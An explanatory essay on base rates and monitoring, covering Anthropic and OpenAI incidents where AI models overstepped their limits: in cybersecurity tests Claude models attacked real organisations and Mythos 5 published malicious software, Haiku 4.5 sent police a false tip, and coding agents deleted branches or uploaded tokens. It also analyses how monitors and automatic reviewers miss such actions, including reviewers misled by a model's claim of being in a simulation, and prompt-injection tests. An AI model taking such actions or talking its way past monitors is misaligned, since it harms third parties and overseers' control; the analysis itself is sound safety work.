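OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking whether its own cybersecurity tests had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same organisation, so there were three incidents.

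Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew it was open. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Irregular was still running its own investigation.

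This was much closer to Equifax than to Target, because Anthropic had no alarm to ignore. It took the lack of one as consistent with a sealed environment. Once staff looked, they found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. Anthropic acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored the logs in real time or checked every route to the internet before the tests.

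Anthropic's checks were unlikely to catch six runs in 141,006. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 5% sample of runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six.

### Six runs in 141,006

Six in 141,006 is a base rate of about 4 per 100,000, roughly twice the rate in Axelsson's calculation. Suppose a monitor had caught all six runs but also flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones, a rate chosen for illustration. It would have raised about 564 false alarms, and only six of its 570 flags, or about 1%, would have been correct.

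Checking 570 flagged runs is possible but slow. The runs in which Claude attacked real systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even at an hour per run, one reviewer would need more than 14 working weeks to judge all the flagged runs.

It also matters whether the 0.4% applies to runs or to actions. To stop an agent in time, a monitor has to judge each action as it happens, and a long run may contain hundreds. Suppose a harmless run has 500 actions, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of them independently. The chance that it flags none is 0.996^500, or about 13%, so it would interrupt about 87% of harmless runs. To interrupt only 0.4% of them, it could wrongly flag at most about one action in 125,000.

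In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in unusual runs, so the true figure would be less extreme. But a false alarm rate that looks excellent for single actions can still be too high for long tasks.

False alarms are more tolerable here than in a hospital or a bank, because wrongly stopping a test doesn't delay a patient's treatment or a customer's payment. A monitor that ended every run it flagged would have stopped 564 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, most of which the company could presumably have repeated. Anthropic would also have lost some information about what its models can do, because the monitor is most likely to flag runs in which a model tries something unusual.

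The base rate is uncertain. The six runs came from only three incidents, and four of them shared the same test and the same flaw. If incidents occur independently, three in 141,006 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4 and 6 incidents per 100,000 runs. The rate also applies to tests that told a model to attack something while its usual safeguards were off. It would probably be much lower for people asking Claude to edit a spreadsheet.

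### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These runs also had internet access. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts in July, and nothing in that search had indicated that any were missing.

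Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. In the method Anthropic described in September, an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

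The seven runs amount to one in about 69 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or roughly 1.3 million for each of the seven. It worked well enough as a filter for another program, but it would have been useless as an alarm for people to answer. Reviewing every flagged transcript at a minute each would have taken about 153,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work by one person.

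Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test, much like a screener finding a planted weapon. It is weaker evidence that the search would find unfamiliar kinds of incidents, because Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, and all four came from tests built by the same partner. The second stage also could not catch a harmful run that the first stage had cleared as harmless.

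The second stage can also fail, because an AI reviewer may accept another AI's explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that review agents' commands in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the most worrying incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems then installed. These monitors accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

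Anthropic's investigators had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September they had concluded that its reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had relied too much on the model's own account. When they edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Reviewers who check whether an action has an innocent explanation will do poorly if the agent has already given them one.

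These tests also involved very few incidents. A monitor that catches 40% of such runs would catch three out of three about 6% of the time, so a perfect score on three cases is weak evidence that a monitor will catch the next one.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an AI incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A company that searches thoroughly therefore takes on duties that a less careful one avoids. Banks have a similar reason not to examine payments just below their thresholds. Anthropic did search and published what it found, but only after another company's incident prompted it to.

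### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's alarm, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description, although the website didn't describe a culprit.

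According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The usual egress controls would have been unlikely to catch the tip, because the test was meant to use the live web, the website was legitimate, and the tip was a few short sentences containing no confidential data. The tip was harmful because it was untrue, which a limit on volume or a search for card numbers can't detect.

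Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police had not known about the tip until then, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". When they searched the website's records, they found that the tip had been labelled as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

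The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on the case, but it also helped the tip go unnoticed. If police staff rarely read messages marked as spam, they would not discover that an AI was sending them, and they might miss a real witness whose message looked like spam.

Anthropic reported only that its September search had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins, so the discovery of the tip does not contradict that search. A search designed to find break-ins can miss many smaller harms. In the report that disclosed the tip, Anthropic also described other cases, including one in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. According to Fortune, most of these cases involved a model that could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction.

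### What the companies changed

Both companies now rely less on someone reading an alarm in time. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones. It flags attempts to probe or leave the test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. Anthropic explained in August that the classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now runs during much of the riskier training. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

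OpenAI still has people decide whether to stop a test, but it changed what they should do when they are unsure. In June, a test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's monitors send the most severe alerts to security staff and researchers at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

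The new rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. The June responders found the source of the scanning. If they had accepted a cybersecurity test as a sufficient explanation, they could have closed the alert within 30 minutes and let the agents continue. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviour staff must escalate regardless of the explanation, and who has the authority to stop a run.

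The number of alerts will matter too. At 30 minutes each, 564 false alarms would take 282 hours of staff time. That is a modest burden over a year, but in a single week of heavy testing it would occupy seven people full-time, and they would soon expect the next alert to be false.

Both companies also tightened limits on outbound traffic. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations and adding detectors for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes. High-risk tests can no longer reach the live internet. Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of security work begun in April. This change could not have prevented the incidents in its July report, because they took place on a partner's system. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and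 to monitor each run as it happens.

Confirming the seal before every run addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Equifax, where a control had once worked and staff assumed it still did. OpenAI has also added automated programs that regularly test whether its controls are working, and decoys that no legitimate program should touch. A decoy can have very high precision because almost nothing harmless will set it off, but it catches only an agent that happens to find it.

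After the false tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the change. But some tests need the real web to be realistic, and a model may behave differently on a copy of it.

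Better monitors can still fail when people overrule them. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. Although harmful items were common in this case, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its flags more precise.

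## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Programmers also run AI agents on their own computers, where a mistake can delete their work or expose their employer's passwords. Until 2026 the usual safeguard was a permission prompt, which showed the programmer the agent's next step and waited for a yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now leaves most of these decisions to another AI model.

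### What the agent asks

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the agent might read some files, edit two of them, run the test, install a missing library and try again. A long task can involve hundreds of such actions. Claude Code reads and searches without asking because these actions rarely do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool's original settings made it ask before every file change and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder or upload a file.

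Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six AI coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked before changing files in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor changed them without asking.

Shell commands are the hardest requests to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Agents can also do the same damage in many ways. If a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, an agent can still delete them with a line of Python.

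Most of the danger Anthropic has recorded comes from agents that do more than the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Attackers can also hide instructions for an agent in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection.

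### From human approval to an automatic reviewer

Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 as an option for some customers. It became available to all users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on most plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Later versions start in auto mode on every plan when someone is working with the agent directly, according to Anthropic's documentation. Programmers can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

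Auto mode first exempts actions that seem safe. These include reading and searching files, and anything covered by a narrow rule the user has written. They also include edits to files inside the project, because programmers can usually undo those with version control. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program.

Everything else goes to a fast filter, an AI model that answers only "block" or "allow" and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action goes ahead. If it answers "block", the same model looks at the action again and reasons through it before deciding.

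The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The explanations could lead it to approve a dangerous step, just as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled some of Anthropic's other monitors. Leaving out the files and web pages keeps any instructions hidden in them from reaching the reviewer directly. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it.

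When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry without interrupting the user.

### The March results

Before releasing the reviewer, Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions: a sample of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to send out confidential data. It used the first set to measure false alarms.

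| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 invented data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, so misses more than doubled. The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

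In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, and the agent might do this by overwriting the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often coding agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the reviewer and ten of them are dangerous. The March rates for real actions then give these results.

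| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | about 8,500 | 0.1% |
| Filter and slower check | 8.3 | 1.7 | about 400 | 2% |

The slower check needlessly blocks the agent about 8,100 fewer times but lets through one additional dangerous action. That tradeoff is good if the action deletes an afternoon's work, but bad if it wipes a company's customer records.

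Even with both stages, about 49 of every 50 blocks would be false alarms. An agent can handle them as long as it does not try to get around the blocks.

The low precision also makes the number of blocks hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful. At 2% precision, nearly all of those blocks would have been mistakes.

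### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic later compared the reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer.

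The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In the worked example, people with the testers' detection rate would stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

Anthropic also reports how often one side caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the rest.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
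|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the reviewer missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and a tired person is unlikely to stop them.

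The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests after many harmless ones, would produce this decline. The vigilance decrement could too, and the published results do not separate the two.

But fatigue cannot explain most of the misses. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would have helped only a little. The testers may have found the commands hard to understand or assumed that a study would not let them do damage. They may also have expected nothing dangerous, as in the low-prevalence effect.

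### Why people approve

Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts if one action in 10,000 were dangerous. At that rate, users would be refusing about 300 times as many actions as the danger alone justifies, presumably because they want the work done differently.

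Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. A plan describes the whole task in plain language, users see far fewer plans than prompts, and a plan is much more likely to contain something they dislike. The same people will push back when they have something they can judge, but they might still miss a dangerous step in a long plan.

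Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off all permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have had no review at all, so one that misses 17% of real overreach is a large improvement for them. But Anthropic said in March that switching to an automatic reviewer was arguably a step backwards for anyone who read every request carefully.

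It is hard to establish how many people read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

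These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think they probably understate the share of people who have become less careful. About three-quarters of respondents also said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the request shows its effect, but it does not help with a command like "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what the script will do.

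Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not necessarily take the same care with approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

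Developers were most likely to skip close review when approving access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, and 36% often did so. A stolen password or database would leave through that access. They were most careful about approving the reading of passwords and other secrets, but 21% often approved that without close review too.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and their colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Warning developers about past accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough.

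Developers who read a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them closely. These developers may be more careful people, or the comparison may give them something concrete to check, which a bare command does not.

### When approval goes wrong

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. They judged that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for the user to make a decision. Some reports involved both.

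In one report, a user of Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to switch the protection off but left it off for too long, as TD Bank did with the rules it paused for recalibration.

People tend to post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions, so these reports show how bad approval failures can be but not how often they happen. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. In 68% of the reports that described what the agent did next, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so a programmer who plans to check the agent's work at the end cannot rely on it to mention that something is missing.

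All of these reports date from before auto mode became the default, and most concern other companies' agents. They are evidence against prompts people cannot understand and against removing prompts without replacing them, but they do not test an automatic reviewer.

### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave it running longer. It published its study in an article that also promotes auto mode, on the same day it announced the new default. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which reduces the risk of bias, but no independent group has repeated the experiment.

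The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone working in a practice folder can reasonably approve a command that would delete it, but might refuse the same command on their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also had only one session to form bad habits, while regular users have had months. The true figure for working programmers could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

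Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the reviewer in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The false alarm rate of 0.4% from March makes such overblocking unlikely, but it came from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff. The commands in the study were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the reviewer's worst problem in March was deciding whether a user had agreed to a risky step. Its 89% catch rate may not carry over to such cases.

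Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred in each mode. Suppose programmers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each did serious harm. If the software flagged 160 sessions with human approval and 420 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common in both modes. The software might well flag more auto mode sessions, for example because they run longer and contain more actions that could trigger a flag. Users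 also choose their mode, and those who expect trouble may prefer to approve actions themselves.

Outside companies ran some of the other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, so the gain did not come only from fixing known examples.

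Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automatic review. Attacks on a model running in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% of the time with Codex's reviewer on. Both tests used invented attacks, and the rates would differ in ordinary work.

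### Willison's case for fixed limits

When auto mode first appeared, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* to relying on AI for this kind of protection. An AI model's answers can vary, so it might block a command one day and allow it the next, and an attacker can keep trying. He would prefer to run agents in a sandbox where fixed rules limit their access to files and the network. An agent cannot leak passwords that are not in the sandbox, however an attacker words the instructions.

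His example was a command that installs the outside software a project already lists. Auto mode allowed this by default because it is routine. On the day of the launch, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used package. A project that accepted the newest version could have installed the malicious code with that command.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (August 2026) accepted that an automatic reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection. He imagined a package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. If the program that fetches the files also steals data, he could not see how auto mode would detect the theft.

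An October experiment supports him on this point. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The dangerous tasks ended in damage 72% of the time with no approval step and 63% of the time with auto mode.

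The test used another company's model as auto mode's reviewer, so the 63% doesn't measure the product people use. But a better model would face the same difficulty, because the request and the command are identical in the dangerous task and its harmless twin. A reviewer that looks only at those must block both tasks or allow both.

The same experiment suggests that AI reviewers err more because of what they are shown than because of poor judgement. Wu, Chen and their colleagues built a system that first runs a command in a sealed copy of the project and records what it changes. An AI reviewer then reads the record and decides whether to keep the result. This design combines Willison's fixed limits with the AI judgement he distrusts. Only 8% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, and the system wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless twins. However, the researchers designed both the system and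 the tasks, and they did not test malicious software that detects a trial run and does no harm until later.

Auto mode also has trouble when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the aim was clear but not how far the agent should go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the reviewer exempts edits to project files, which made up 37% of all the agent's changes. Agents that could not use the normal command for a job sometimes got the same effect by editing a file.

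Among the actions the reviewer checked, it missed 70% of the overreach and blocked 32% of the permitted actions. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose the hardest requests. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since Ji's team tested it in the spring. The result shows how much a miss rate depends on the mix of requests.

Fixed limits also cause problems. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox did not fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests, and users who had to approve repeated exceptions eventually turned the sandbox off. Others let the agent destroy files it had permission to change because the task required them. A programmer can use a sandbox and an automatic reviewer together, as Anthropic recommended at the launch.

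### Rules that people write themselves

Another way to fix limits in advance is to let users write them. Yan tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

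One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. People in the third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
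| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model review first | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | about 40% |

The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action was still statistically significant, but the difference from model review was not.

The rules did poorly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Every attempt to read private data was overreach, but only 10 of the 35 participants had chosen "never" for it.

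This is a weak argument against Willison, because the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, as a sandbox would have done. The study suggests that ordinary users are reluctant to set firm limits, so someone else may have to choose the defaults.

Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The difference may be partly due to how often harmful actions appeared. Seven of Yan's 18 actions (39%) were overreach, so participants saw something questionable every few prompts and had reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones.

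Yan did not vary how common overreach was, so this is only an inference, and one result counts against it. In the group with model review, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, but those participants blocked no more of it than people who saw all 18 actions. Perhaps people stay alert once harm is reasonably common, and making it more common doesn't make them more alert.

The two studies also differ in other ways. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while the testers read commands. The day had only 18 actions, which leaves little time for fatigue. Overreach was often mild. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not called for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

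The gap of about six percentage points between the first two groups in the table is a difference between two sets of human decisions, not between people and a model. The model in the second group could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, so a person approved every one that went ahead. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance.

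On its own, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. If it had blocked what it flagged, as Claude Code's reviewer does, it would have stopped all the overreach, but the assistant would have had to find another way to do three of its tasks. That 27% false alarm rate is tolerable in a day when seven of 18 actions are bad, but with ten dangerous actions in 100,000, it would produce about 27,000 false alarms. If each one went to a person, users would be clicking through prompts again.

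## Breast cancer screening: automating part of the routine reading

Much of the evidence on automatic approval in coding agents comes from invented attacks or from a company that sells the product. Breast cancer screening has stronger evidence from a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, in which software took over part of the routine reading. Radiologists read breast X-rays, called mammograms, and either clear each woman or recall her for more tests. Nearly all of the women are healthy. In the trial, radiologists found cancer in about five or six of every 1,000.

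### Two readers for every mammogram

Most European programmes, like the Australian one described earlier, have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which means a second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each additional cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so they have a strong reason to automate some of this work.

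### Sorting by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second reader. A commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

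The software also advised the radiologists, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could turn on marks showing suspicious spots after first reading the mammogram without them. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the software was obviously wrong.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all the women.

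| | Software and one or two readers | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the software, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. This is much better than the result of the laboratory version of breast screening described earlier, where planted targets almost tripled false alarms.

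The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial took place in one country, with one program, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists. But Gommers (2026) reports in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* that a Danish programme also improved after introducing similar sorting, finding 17% more cancers with 32% fewer false alarms and 34% less reading. Other changes over the same years could explain part of that improvement.

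### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers does not show how many the radiologists missed, so researchers estimate that by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These are the best available check because they are found independently of the radiologists and the software. A woman notices a lump, a doctor takes a sample, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis, whatever score her mammogram had.

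Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that after two years, the software group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The difference of 12% could easily be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives a plausible range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its target. It is good evidence that dropping most second readings did not do much harm, but weak evidence that the new system reduced interval cancers.

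The trial's detection rates look more impressive. Researchers calculate them by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

software group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet after two years, doctors had found 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the rest would be cancers still undetected in the control group.

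Some of those cancers would probably turn up at the next screening, so the software's benefit was to find them earlier. Others might never have caused any harm. Finding a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it matters because doctors usually treat it anyway. Gommers puts overdiagnosis at up to 10% of the cancers that screening finds. In each MASAI group, radiologists found three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring because these are among the cancers least likely to become dangerous. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

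The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82, even in hindsight. Some of those 82 cancers may have grown after the screening. On the other hand, an overlooked slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening, so it never counts as an interval cancer. These problems matter less when researchers compare two randomly assigned groups, because new, fast-growing cancers should be about equally common in both.

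### How sorting changes prevalence

In the control group, radiologists found about one cancer per 200 women. Results for the first 80,000 women in the trial show that sorting gave the readers groups with very different cancer rates.

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
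| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist reading mammograms with a score of 10 sees cancer often, so the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker. It should be stronger for a radiologist reading those with scores of 1 to 7, because at 50 mammograms an hour she would find a cancer only about once every 100 hours, and she can see that the software gave them low scores.

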